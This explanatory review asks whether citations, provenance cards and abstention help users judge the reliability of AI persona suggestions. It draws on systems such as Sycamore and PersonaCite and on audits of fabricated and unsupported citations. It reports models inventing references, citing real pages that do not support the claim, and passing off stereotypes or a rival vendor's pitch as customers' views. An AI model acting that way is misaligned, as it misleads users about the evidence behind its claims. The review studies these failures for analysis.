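# References and provenance on AI persona suggestions: do they help users judge reliability?

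## What a reference on a persona's suggestion can show

A persona is a role that a developer or user gives to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One line of instruction ("You are a pharmacist") is often enough to set the role. Companies use personas to comment on drafts, stand in for customers before a product is built, tutor and entertain. A model can write fluently in almost any role, with or without evidence about the person or group it portrays, so designers have begun to attach citations, source tags, retrieved documents and notes on what the persona can and cannot know. Whether these additions help people tell a well-founded suggestion from an unfounded one depends first on what a reference can show.

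The term "persona" predates generative AI. *How Is Generative AI Used for Persona Development?* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 articles, describes personas in product design as fictitious characters that represent a product's archetypal users. A design team would interview or survey customers, then write a profile with a name, habits and goals to keep those customers in mind. A language model can now write such a profile in seconds, with or without source data, and then answer questions in character. The review found major gaps in how researchers evaluate AI-generated personas.

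### Kinds of persona and kinds of contribution

Four kinds of persona matter here. An expert persona speaks as a member of a profession, such as a cardiologist commenting on a patient leaflet. A typical-user persona speaks for a group, such as online pharmacy customers over seventy. A named-person persona imitates a real individual, as in the prompt "Edit this the way Stephen King would." The fourth kind is an assistant with a set manner, which has a style but no biography, such as a bank's chatbot whose developers told it to be warm and brief.

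*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, divides personas differently, into demographic personas, which draw on statistical stereotypes the model learned in training, character personas, which represent well-known real or fictional people, and individualized personas, which developers build from one person's data. Under that scheme, the cardiologist and the elderly pharmacy customer are both demographic personas that a short prompt calls up. But readers want the cardiologist to be right and the customer to be representative, and a reference that establishes one can leave the other unsettled.

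*Whose Personae?* (2025), a study of how researchers write personas into their prompts, separates two forms. The "You are" form gives the model a role. In the "I am" form, the researcher plays a user with stated traits ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids"), and the model replies to that user. Only the "You are" form produces suggestions from a persona, so this section covers only that form.

A persona seems to change a model's writing style more than its knowledge. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with and without twelve persona prompts, eight of them for experts in areas such as mathematics and coding. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where another language model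 grades open-ended answers, expert personas raised the scores for writing, reasoning, extracting information and science, but lowered them for coding, mathematics and the humanities. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a structured format that the grader scored highly, since the persona added no facts. In one example, a model was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice. It gave the right answer, 35/36, without the mathematician persona, but with the persona it counted nine outcomes below three when there is only one.

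Some of the models were small open ones such as Mistral-7B, and the models trained to imitate long chains of reasoning improved overall with nearly any persona, relevant or not, so not every system should be expected to show the same loss. But models can evidently sound like experts easily, so readers need other evidence to judge whether what they say is right.

A persona contribution is one claim, opinion or piece of advice that the model gives in its role. Some contributions are factual claims, as when the cardiologist persona states that grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in the blood. Others are reports of what someone thinks, such as the pharmacy customer's remark that people over seventy dislike paying by phone. Still others are advice, such as a novelist persona's "Cut your first paragraph." A single sentence often mixes all three. The distinction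 matters because the grapefruit claim is true or false whoever makes it, a report of opinion can be wrong about the particular people it describes, and advice needs a reason that connects it to the facts.

### Grounding and its devices

Grounding means tying what a persona contributes to identifiable evidence outside the model. The simplest device is an inline reference (a link, citation or source tag) placed at the claim it is meant to support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on systems that write text with evidence attached, and found inline citations in 62% of them. Other designs list sources separately, name the source within the sentence, highlight the words that a source influenced, or quote the source directly. Schreieder and colleagues note that an inline citation lets a user check each claim, while a quotation or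 highlight also leads the user to the exact passage. References that precise are still uncommon. In 12% of the papers the reference points to a single sentence and in 40% to a paragraph. In another 43% it points to a whole document, so the reader has to find the relevant passage.

Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard retrieval augmentation produces no references unless a developer adds a mechanism for them. Among approaches that use outside evidence, 58% fetch it before the model writes, while 18% look for support after the model writes, which means the reference cannot have shaped the claim beside it.

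A citation might mean that a document supports a statement, or that the model based the statement on that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as a link from a statement to a document that supports it, but stresses that attributing something means naming its cause. If a model writes a sentence from memory and cites a document that supports it, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the sentence didn't come from that document. Correctness may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether grapefruit interacts with simvastatin. It is not enough for a persona presented as based on customer interviews, because the reader couldn't tell whether the model started from the interviews or wrote from stereotype and found a matching interview afterwards.

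Provenance is the record of where a statement, or a persona's data, came from. An inline reference gives the provenance of one sentence. The provenance of a whole persona needs a fuller document, and *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) proposes a "provenance card" for typical-user personas. The card would list the data's source channels and dates, how the developers collected the data, the underlying model, the number of users and messages behind the persona, and which topics have evidence and which lack it.

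The remaining devices show a persona's limits. A capability statement, such as a disclaimer, describes what the persona can or cannot know or do. Grammarly, a writing assistant, displayed one beside Expert Review, a feature that offered AI-written advice under the names of real authors. Grammarly stated there that the references to experts were "for informational purposes only". Abstention means that the persona declines to answer because it lacks adequate evidence. Truss builds abstention into PersonaCite because personas that rely only on a prompt tend to invent plausible user opinions.

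Not every mention of evidence is a reference. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of ordinary chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026) distinguish between wording that suggests evidence, material that a user can inspect, and ways for a user to ask for more. In their example, an assistant writes that applications close on Friday "according to the agency's official notice". The phrase mentions a document without showing it. A link would let the user read the notice, but would not establish that the notice gives Friday as the date. An offer to check the notice would give the user a way to ask for more, but the answer may come from the same system that made the claim. Personas often use wording that suggests evidence, such as "In my thirty years as a cardiologist", which refers to experience that never happened.

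### Four things a reference might establish

In an invented example, an online pharmacy asks a persona called Ruth, a 72-year-old customer, what she thinks of its app. The model writes, as Ruth: "People my age give up when the app asks for a login code. You should drop the code." A link after the first sentence leads to a customer forum post that reads: "Customers in their seventies give up as soon as that code screen appears."

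A reader who follows the link can check whether the source exists and supports the claim. Some source links in Grammarly's Expert Review led to spam sites or unrelated pages, according to The Decoder's *Grammarly's AI writing tips claim inspiration from experts* (2026), which cites reporting in The Verge. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines an exact test of support. A sentence *s* that a reader can interpret on its own, once the time is fixed, is attributable to the passages *P* that the system supplies if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*." The test was developed for question-answering, summaries and descriptions of tables, without personas. A source can be real and on topic but still not support a claim's details. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), a paper on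 automated source-checking, the claim gives 500 participants from 12 countries, while the source reports 500 volunteers from 8 nations.

Ruth's opening sentence passes the test, since "According to the post, customers in their seventies give up when the app asks for a login code" is a fair account of the post. But the sentence had to be interpreted first. Rashkin and colleagues require an evaluator to spell out what a sentence means in context before judging it, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." "He" refers to a real person there, but Ruth doesn't exist and has no age, so the evaluator has to decide whether "people my age" means a group of real customers, the author of the post or a character in a prompt. An evaluator can easily make this decision without noticing, and it can hide a failure in what the reference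 has to establish next.

*Ownership.* Does the view belong to the person or group portrayed? Suppose a forty-one-year-old who sells a rival login system wrote the forum post. The post still contains the claim, but it isn't the view of anybody in their seventies, and the model has presented a salesman's pitch as a customer's opinion. Personas that designers build from data can mix sources in a similar way, even when every reference is accurate. *Generative AI personas considered harmful?* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) recalls an objection from 2006 that one part of a profile may come from source A and another from source B, with no assurance that the two describe the same people.

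The problem is plainer when the persona is a named person. In March 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton pasted a colleague's draft into Expert Review, as he describes in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. The feature proposed opening with sensory imagery, under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. An explanation below traced the idea to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*. The book exists and may well open scenes that way, but Carreyrou had not given this advice. Strictly, the reference also fails on support, because a book can use a technique without recommending it, but a user who recognised the title could easily take it as proof that the advice was his. The reading service Rebind does secure ownership. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026),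 Rebind contracts scholars for hours of original commentary on great books and quotes them verbatim, with attribution, in the user's conversation.

*Typicality.* Now suppose a real customer of seventy-two wrote the post. Her complaint does come from a member of the group, but it may not be typical. If the pharmacy holds 400 comments on the login from customers over seventy, and 380 of them report no trouble, the model can link to any of the other 20, quote it exactly and still give the designers a false picture. A link to a single comment can't reveal this because it doesn't show the total number of comments. The professionals whom Truss interviewed raised the same difficulty of telling one person's opinion from a general pattern in noisy internet data, which is why the proposed provenance card includes counts of users and messages. Counts help only so far, because people who post on forums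 are not a random sample of customers. The problem is also older than language models. Amin and colleagues list small samples among the standing criticisms of personas that researchers write by hand.

Typicality also matters for named people, where it means being typical of that person's body of work. If a critic praised a novel at twenty and spent the next forty years retracting that praise, a reference to the praise would be genuine but would not represent most of what the critic wrote about the novel.

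*Inference.* Even if nearly all customers over seventy do give up at the code screen, it does not follow that the pharmacy should drop the code. The code may protect prescription records. Customers may give up because it expires after thirty seconds, in which case a longer limit would serve them better than no code. The forum post describes a difficulty but contains no recommendation, so it does not support the advice itself, and a reader who skims is unlikely to notice the gap. Supporting the advice would take something like a trial of several login designs, together with a judgement about how much security the pharmacy is willing to give up.

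So Ruth's suggestion can have a working link to a real post that supports her words and still misstate whose view it is, how common it is and what the pharmacy should do. Even a suggestion that passed on every count might be false, because its source might be wrong, as when a survey of the right people is badly done. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's quality and truth out of their test, to be evaluated separately.

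How much of this a reader needs depends on the contribution. The grapefruit claim needs little more than support from a good source, and it matters little that no cardiologist stands behind the persona. A report of opinion needs ownership and, if it is presented as a group's view, typicality. Advice in a group's name needs all of these. An assistant with a set manner portrays nobody, so ownership and typicality mostly don't apply. Much of the best evidence on references comes from experiments with ordinary chatbots. Those results should carry over fairly well to an expert persona's factual claims, but less well to a persona like Ruth, whose likeliest errors are ones that an ordinary chatbot seldom has occasion to make.

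### Trust, reliance and discrimination

A designer could measure users' trust or their reliance to find out whether adding references to a persona helped. Asking users how reliable they find the persona measures trust, while observing whether they act on its suggestions or agree with them measures reliance. Biswas and Lin follow earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice. A user with a deadline, for example, may follow advice from a persona she doesn't much trust. Neither trust nor reliance is good or bad in itself. An increase in either after the designer adds references might reflect better judgement or more overreliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong or unfounded.

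An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by measuring discrimination, which is the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the rate for unsound ones. A suggestion is sound if adequate evidence supports it. Someone who accepts every sound suggestion and no unsound one scores 100 points, and someone who accepts both at the same rate scores zero, whatever that rate is. (Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.) To compute discrimination, the experimenter has to know in advance which suggestions are sound, which is hard for facts and much harder for opinions that a persona attributes to a group.

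Here is an example with invented numbers. Without references, users accept 70% of a persona's suggestions, sound and unsound alike, so discrimination is zero. The designer adds references. Their mere presence is reassuring, and users who do not open them now accept 80% of suggestions, again regardless of soundness. One user in ten does open them. Those who check accept 95% of the sound suggestions and only 20% of the unsound ones. Overall acceptance is then

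sound: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5%

unsound: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

Discrimination has risen from 0 to 7.5 points, but users also accept more unsound suggestions than before, 74% against 70%, because reassuring nine users in ten raised acceptance more than the tenth user's scrutiny lowered it. A study with equal numbers of sound and unsound suggestions that recorded only overall acceptance would find a rise from 70% to about 78%, but could not show whether that rise was an improvement.

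Enough checking would fix this. If a share *c* of users check, users overall accept 80 − 60*c* per cent of unsound suggestions. That falls below the original 70 per cent only when more than one user in six checks.

| Share of users who check | Accept sound | Accept unsound | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 10% | 81.5% | 74% | 7.5 points |
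| One in six | 82.5% | 70% | 12.5 points |
| 30% | 84.5% | 62% | 22.5 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 points |

The figure of one in six depends on the invented numbers. Let *b* be the rate at which users accept unsound suggestions without references, *a* the rate among users who see references but don't open them, and *u* the rate among users who check. References reduce the number of unsound suggestions accepted only if the share of users who check, *c*, is greater than (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *u*). The numerator is how much the mere look of a reference raises acceptance, and the denominator is how much checking lowers it. If references reassured nobody, any checking would be a gain, so experiments need to measure both how many people check and how references affect those who never click.

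References can still be worthwhile when they lead users to accept more errors. At the 10% checking rate, out of 1,000 sound and 1,000 unsound suggestions, users accept 115 more sound ones and 40 more unsound ones than they did without references. The references are a net benefit if accepting an unsound suggestion does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. That trade-off may be acceptable for headlines, but it plainly is not for doses of a medicine.

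The example also makes references look more useful than they are, because it assumes that checking exposes four in five unsound suggestions. Opening Ruth's link would not expose her, because the post exists and supports the claim, so a conscientious user would be reassured. Suppose instead that only half of the unsound suggestions fail on support, and that the other half have accurate references but fail on ownership, typicality or inference. Users who check accept 20% of the first half and 95% of the second, where the link holds up, for an average of 57.5%. If one user in ten checks, discrimination is now 3.75 points, half what it was. For references to reduce the number of unsound suggestions that users accept, more than four in nine users must now check, up from one in six.

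## How personas are built to cite evidence, and what the transcripts show

Ruth and her forum link are fictional, but developers have built personas that produce similar links. The two most relevant here, PersonaCite and Sycamore, are typical-user personas. In both, the system looks for evidence first, answers only from what it finds, and declines to answer if it finds nothing.

### From interview to answer

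In *Sycamore*, Nguyen, van den Brandt and Gehlenborg (2026) wanted feedback on Geranium, a search engine that finds charts of genomic data for scientists to adapt. Few people are qualified to test such a tool, and an earlier study of it had reached only seven experts. So Nguyen and colleagues had language models play genomics researchers, run searches and comment on the results.

To build its personas, Sycamore reuses 20 interviews from van den Brandt, L'Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visualization Authoring Techniques for Genomics Data*. The interviewees spent 50 to 90 minutes talking through charts they had made, and two coders then labelled the transcripts by topic. Van den Brandt and colleagues drew five personas from the interviews, which differ in whether the work is mainly biological or computational, how much of it is automated, and whether the charts are for their maker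 or for others. For example, "Biologists" automate little and mostly make charts for themselves, while "Software Engineers" automate a great deal and make charts for other people. For Sycamore, Nguyen and colleagues took 3,270 labelled excerpts and wrote a short profile for each persona they ran, covering its job, skills and audience.

The excerpts then need an index. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Nguyen and colleagues put every excerpt through one of these models, along with its topic labels, and stored the results. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and a program computes the cosine similarity between the question *q* and each excerpt *e*:

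cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The search covers only interviewees who belong to the persona. This partly secures ownership, because a Biologist persona can't cite a software engineer's complaint.

The program takes a set number of the closest excerpts. If none reaches a similarity of 0.45, the persona declines to answer. Otherwise, a small language model reads the excerpts and discards irrelevant ones. If none remain, the persona also declines. The second check is needed because cosine similarity measures shared subject matter, so a question about why someone gave up on a charting program will score well against an excerpt that merely names or praises the program.

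Finally, a larger model writes the answer in the first person. It is instructed to use only the surviving excerpts and to cite the interviewees they came from. One Bioinformatician persona mentions "something I value when I make interactive genome plots (P6)", where P6 is an interviewee's number. A session with a Computational Biologist cites P9, P12 and P5, so the "I" in that transcript refers to at least three people. When there isn't enough evidence, the persona gives a fixed reply, such as "I don't have enough information to answer that based on my experiences."

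Some of these steps are more dependable than others. Ordinary code runs the search and applies the threshold the same way each time. But the rule that the answer must stay within the excerpts is only a request in a prompt, and a model can add something from its training and still print "(P6)" at the end of the sentence.

### Role prompts and profiles written in advance

A persona made by a role prompt alone doesn't search for sources, so the model answers from what it learned in training. Because there is no search that could return no results, the persona answers every question.

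Other developers condense interviews or survey data into a profile of perhaps a page and give it to the model at the start of each conversation. The persona is then based on real people, but it cannot cite their words because the profile no longer contains them. If a designer asks about something the profile leaves out, the model role-plays an answer. Truss makes this objection to earlier personas built from data, and designed PersonaCite to search for evidence again at every turn.

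Retrieval might make a persona more accurate as well as easier to trace. The best test of the effect on accuracy comes from imitations of real individuals, without citations. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model predict 188 people's later interview answers from their earlier ones. Another model scored each prediction 0 if it was contradictory or irrelevant, 1/3 if it was broadly in the right direction but its core content was missing or different, 2/3 if the main content matched but the details differed, and 1 if it matched fully.

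Across four models, adding the person's screening questionnaire and earlier conversation to the question raised the score by 0.062 to 0.087. The form of this evidence made less difference. A summary of about 100 words that kept concrete facts scored 0.264, while one that described only general traits scored 0.248. Everything the person had said up to that point scored 0.025 higher than the factual summary but was about three times as long.

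To control for length, Qin and colleagues gave the model a set of the person's own sentences that was no longer than the summary, chosen for the words they shared with the question. In a test with 500 new people, these sentences beat the summary by 0.013 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.022), after an earlier test had been inconclusive. But they did no detectably better than the last things the person had said, cut to the same length, so it isn't clear that searching for relevant sentences caused the improvement.

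These scores are low. An average of 0.264 is below the grade for a prediction that gets only the general direction right. Even with the whole conversation up to the question, the average was 0.324. A model assigned the grades, and there were no human ratings to check them against, but they give little reason to expect a persona to predict people well just because it has their words. The stronger argument for retrieval is that readers can go back to a sentence somebody said.

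### PersonaCite and the place of the reference

Nguyen and colleagues modelled their procedure on PersonaCite, a system that imports customers' posts from social media and other channels as text, images and video transcripts. A model sorts this material into topics and derives the personas from it, and the system stores each persona with an index of the posts. A designer can then interview a persona, or show it a mock-up, a feature description or a landing page and ask for a reaction. Google's Gemini conducts the conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o does most of the other processing.

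At each turn, the system retrieves posts and restricts the reply to what they support. If there are too few posts, the persona declines to answer and says which topics the data covers. If the pharmacy from the earlier example built Ruth this way and asked her about home delivery, which no customer had mentioned, she should reply that there is no evidence on it. A persona built from a role prompt would give an opinion instead.

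PersonaCite has far more material to draw on than Sycamore, but it is harder to know who wrote it. Van den Brandt and colleagues asked each interviewee for two charts of their own, partly to confirm that the person qualified. Social media posts come with no such check, so posts by someone selling a rival login system could shape the Ruth persona without anybody noticing.

PersonaCite and Sycamore also show references at different times. PersonaCite provides a summary after the conversation that links each claim to the posts behind it, which is closer to a bibliography with the claims written out. Sycamore's references are inline in the sense used here. The session viewer that Nguyen and colleagues released for Sycamore shows the cited excerpts next to the reply and tags each turn on which the persona declined.

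A summary puts all the claims in one place, where a colleague who missed the conversation can work through them. But a designer who asks six follow-up questions has built on the first answer before seeing its source. The summary also restates what the persona said and can lose a "sometimes" or an "in my case", so the link may support the summary better than it supports the original reply. And unless the system records which posts it retrieved for each reply, its citations may be correct but not faithful, linking a claim to a post that fits but had no part in producing it.

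Truss did not test PersonaCite's replies against what customers actually thought. The evaluation relied on the views of 14 professionals who tried the system, so it is evidence that such a persona can be built, but little evidence of how often the linked sources support its replies.

### Who writes the page number

A language model writes a page number as it writes anything else, by producing a likely continuation, and "p. 47" is about as likely as "p. 52". Some developers therefore don't have the model generate page numbers. *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about 36 reports on waste and recycling in cities, totalling about 2,800 pages. Its prompt begins "You are an expert assistant on waste lifecycles", which gives it an expert persona without a biography.

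When the developers' software extracts text from a report, it records the file and page of every passage. It keeps that record attached when it cuts the text into pieces of about 2,500 characters. For each question, the main search finds 40 candidate pieces, a second model ranks them, and the best 12 go to the language model with their page numbers. The model doesn't have to invent these numbers because they come from the documents' metadata.

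SpheriCity's fullest mode uses two search methods, each of which leads to a separate draft, and a model then merges the drafts under a prompt that tells it to cite reports in the form "(*filename*, p. N)". Because the model copies the page numbers itself, it could miscopy one or attach it to the wrong sentence. Qayyum and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces the risk of fabricated references without eliminating it, and they did not measure how often errors occur. In a stricter design, the model would mark each sentence with a code for the passage it used, and ordinary software would look up the page, print it, and reject any code that didn't match a retrieved passage. Sycamore's interviewee numbers could also be wrong, since the model writes them too, but each transcript stores the retrieved excerpts, so an analyst can check whether P6 was among them.

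None of these designs prevents a model from misusing a real page, so an answer can be wrong even when its page numbers are right. Six sustainability experts reviewed SpheriCity's answers, and one found that some treated Florida as a city. Other answers referred to the report on Athens, Georgia, in response to questions about a group of cities that doesn't include Athens. One answer about Southeast Asia included Panama City.

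### Fourteen personas and seven experts

Sycamore's transcripts allow a comparison of what personas say with and without evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran seven grounded personas: two Computational Biologists, two Bioinformaticians, two Software Engineers and one Biologist. They also ran seven ungrounded personas, which had no profiles or interviews. These all used the same prompt, which described a genomics researcher in general terms, and differed only through randomness in text generation.

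All fourteen personas went through the same session as the human experts, except that they read a description of Geranium instead of watching a demonstration. They described their work, reacted to the tool and its gallery, and made nine searches. Three searches used words, three used an image, and three used a specification, which is a chart written as code in the Gosling language. At the end, each persona ranked the three search methods.

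| | Human experts | Grounded personas | Ungrounded personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred search method | Image overall | Code (4), image (3) | Code (all 7) |
| Turns declined, out of 13 | Not applicable | 6 to 9 | 0 |
| Attention to newcomers' difficulties | High | Low | Low to absent |
| Attention to loading and converting data | Low | Medium | High |
| Interest in adapting an existing chart | Medium | High | High |

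The ratings in the last three rows are provisional. One person assigned them after reading two transcripts closely and scanning the rest with the help of keywords. The rankings and refusals come directly from the records.

The grounded personas declined 48 of 91 turns, or 53%. The evidence check didn't apply to turns that asked only for a preference or an overall opinion. If, as seems likely, this exempted the reactions to the tool and the gallery and the closing remarks, each persona had only ten turns it could decline. The grounded personas would then have declined 69% of those turns, and one Software Engineer would have declined nine of its ten. These rates are less surprising given that the interviewees had described how they make charts and had not commented on Geranium's search results. A persona that judges those results is therefore extrapolating even when it has a relevant excerpt.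 The ungrounded personas declined no turns, which is expected because they had no evidence check.

All seven ungrounded personas ranked code first, images second and words last, for nearly identical reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model was echoing Geranium's own purpose, which is to supply charts as editable code. A design team might mistake this agreement among seven simulated researchers for a strong result, even though it came from running what was effectively the same prompt seven times.

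The grounded personas disagreed with one another, but the interviews may not be the reason. These personas also had different profiles, with different jobs and skill levels, while the ungrounded personas shared one generic description. Either difference could have produced the variety. Separating the two would take at least one more group, with the seven profiles but no interviews. If those personas also split between code and images, the profiles would be enough to explain the disagreement. The two Computational Biologists searched the same group of interviewees, but one ranked images first and the other ranked code first, which is a hint that something besides the evidence affected the rankings. With only one or two runs of each persona, that could be the profiles or luck. A ranking is also a preference, so it may not have gone through the evidence check at all.

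The grounded personas came closer than the other personas to matching the human experts, who were three postdoctoral researchers, two graduate students and two undergraduates. The experts liked searching by image, and favoured code only when they were fluent in Gosling and knew what they wanted. One grounded persona gave a similar reason for choosing images, saying it could judge visual fit quickly. Still, four of the seven grounded personas preferred code, and neither group of personas said much about newcomers, though the experts reported that Gosling can feel "intimidating" at first.

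Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the personas missed this because the people behind them were mostly technical. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interviews contain the complaint. Van den Brandt and colleagues report that Bioinformaticians and some Computational Biologists found Gosling and similar tools hard to learn, and they name six interviewees who had trouble. One of them, P6, said that Gosling "felt a little harder than it should have been". A Bioinformatician persona that ranked Gosling code first cites P6 on the value of interactive plots. The citation may be accurate, but a reader who followed it would find a real researcher who likes interactive plots, and would have no reason to suspect that the same researcher had struggled with the tool the persona was recommending.

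Four grounded personas also wanted Geranium to work alongside existing genome browsers, the programs scientists use to scroll through a genome. No interviewee had asked for this. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees used such browsers, so the request is a sensible guess, and Nguyen and Gehlenborg had argued elsewhere for building search tools into existing software. But the closest the interviews came was P3's description of working with one browser and a general remark from P18 about easy installation. The personas had turned a description of current practice into a request, much as Ruth turned a complaint about login codes into advice to drop them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating such points as hypotheses to test with real users, which seems right, though someone must first notice that the point goes beyond its source.

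### Moving the threshold

The refusal rate depends heavily on the threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues set at 0.45 to be cautious. A lower threshold would let the personas answer more often from weaker evidence. Suppose a designer asks 100 questions, and the interviews contain adequate evidence for 60 of them. The program relies only on similarity scores, and some misleading excerpts score higher than some good ones.

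| Threshold | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Share of answers that are unsupported | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 57 | 28 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.45 | 42 | 8 | 16% | 18 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 1 | 5% | 42 |

Raising the setting from 0.30 to 0.45 removes 20 unsupported answers but also 15 supported ones. That is worthwhile if an unsupported answer does more than three-quarters as much harm as a supported one does good. Raising it again to 0.60 removes only seven more unsupported answers and another 24 supported ones, so the harm would have to be more than 3.4 times the good. A team collecting ideas for a first sketch might well choose the lowest setting, but a team about to remove a security feature should not.

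Sycamore's results can't fill in a table like this because nobody sorted the 48 declined turns by whether they had adequate evidence. The figure of 0.45 can't simply be copied into another system either, because the same texts would score differently with another embedding model or without the topic labels that Sycamore adds to each excerpt.

A better threshold also does not improve the reader's own judgement. A designer who believes everything the persona says will accept 28 unsupported answers at the lowest setting in the example and eight at the middle one, but has a discrimination of zero at both. The refusals prevent some errors, and the citations are supposed to help the designer with the remaining eight. Sycamore's transcripts can't show whether they do, since no reader had to decide which answers to act on. A test would need to give designers the same answers with and without the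 interviewee numbers, including a few like the request for browser support, and record which ones they accept.

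## Audits of whether cited sources are real, relevant and true to the person portrayed

Auditors can check references without asking readers, by looking up the sources and counting how many exist and support the claims beside them. Nearly all such audits cover ordinary chatbots and research tools without a persona, so they apply most directly to the factual claims of an expert persona. A smaller group of studies compares the answers of personas that imitate real people with what those people said.

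### References that do not exist

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for reading lists in 40 areas of computer science. They requested 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, with authors, title, venue and year. Software then searched for every title in DBLP (a computer-science bibliography) and Google Scholar, and on the open web if neither had it. It compared the model's title letter by letter with the closest match and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. A reference passed if it scored above 0.9, which allows a long title to differ by a word or two.

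Of the 331,809 references that the software could read, 50.3% failed. Failure rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 (August 2025) to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025). The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), 50.9% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). Recent references failed most often, presumably because the models had seen few recent papers in training. The failure rate was 27.6% for references dated 2000 and 98.8% for those dated 2025.

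Users would not necessarily encounter rates like these, because the prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list. A model that could recall only four suitable papers had to invent the other six or disobey the prompt. Web search made little difference on average (52.7% without it, 54.8% with it), but Xu and colleagues switched it on through a third-party service and acknowledge that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools. The figures therefore describe models required to supply a fixed number of references from memory. A persona created only by a role prompt is in a similar position when a user insists on sources.

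Matching titles is a sound way to find invented papers. When the team checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand, they found only eight mistakes, all among the rejected ones. But the software ignores the other details, so it accepts a real title with the wrong author, which is a serious gap for a persona that speaks as a named scholar. It also rejects real papers with garbled titles, an error people make too. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that cite the same real article under the same wrong title, which may have come from a website's "cite" button.

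Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses opened. If one didn't, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Across ten models whose answers came from a 2025 benchmark, invented addresses ranged from 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) to 13.3%, and dead addresses of both kinds ranged from 5.4% (GPT-4.1) to 18.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. The true rates of invention could be lower, because a real page that the archive never captured would also count as invented, though Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative.

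Software can easily catch dead links. Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that tests each link, then let them revise their answers. Confirmed dead links fell from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although paywalls, timeouts and blocked requests left 10% to 20% of links unclassified. The program checks only whether a page opens, so it would have passed the links in Grammarly's Expert Review that led to spam sites.

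### Pages that open but do not support the claim

In medicine, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced an automated audit called SourceCheckup, which agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Models without web access, such as Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search gave no invented addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one claim that its references did not support.

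Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 medical questions to seven models and found that 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, lacked full support from their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. This implies that unsupported statements cluster. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would have full support only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers had it. In the remaining answers, roughly 60% of statements lacked support, assuming that answers were of similar length. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the others.

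Newer models still have the problem. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, reported on 14 models that wrote research reports with citations. For each claim and its cited page, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the stated facts. A language model made the last two judgements, and the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts on facts to calibrate it. Since a supported claim presumably needs a working link to a relevant page, subtracting each rate from the one before shows what becomes of 100 typical citations:

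| Model | Link fails | Page is off topic | Page is on topic but does not support the claim | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 13 | 32 | 49 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | 12 | 48 | 39 |

A reader who only checks whether the page opens would catch none of GPT-5.4's 52 bad citations. A reader who also glances at the topic would catch six, about 12%. Catching the other 46 requires finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the claim. In the earlier worked example, users who opened references rejected 80% of unsound suggestions, which is too high a rate for users who check in a hurry.

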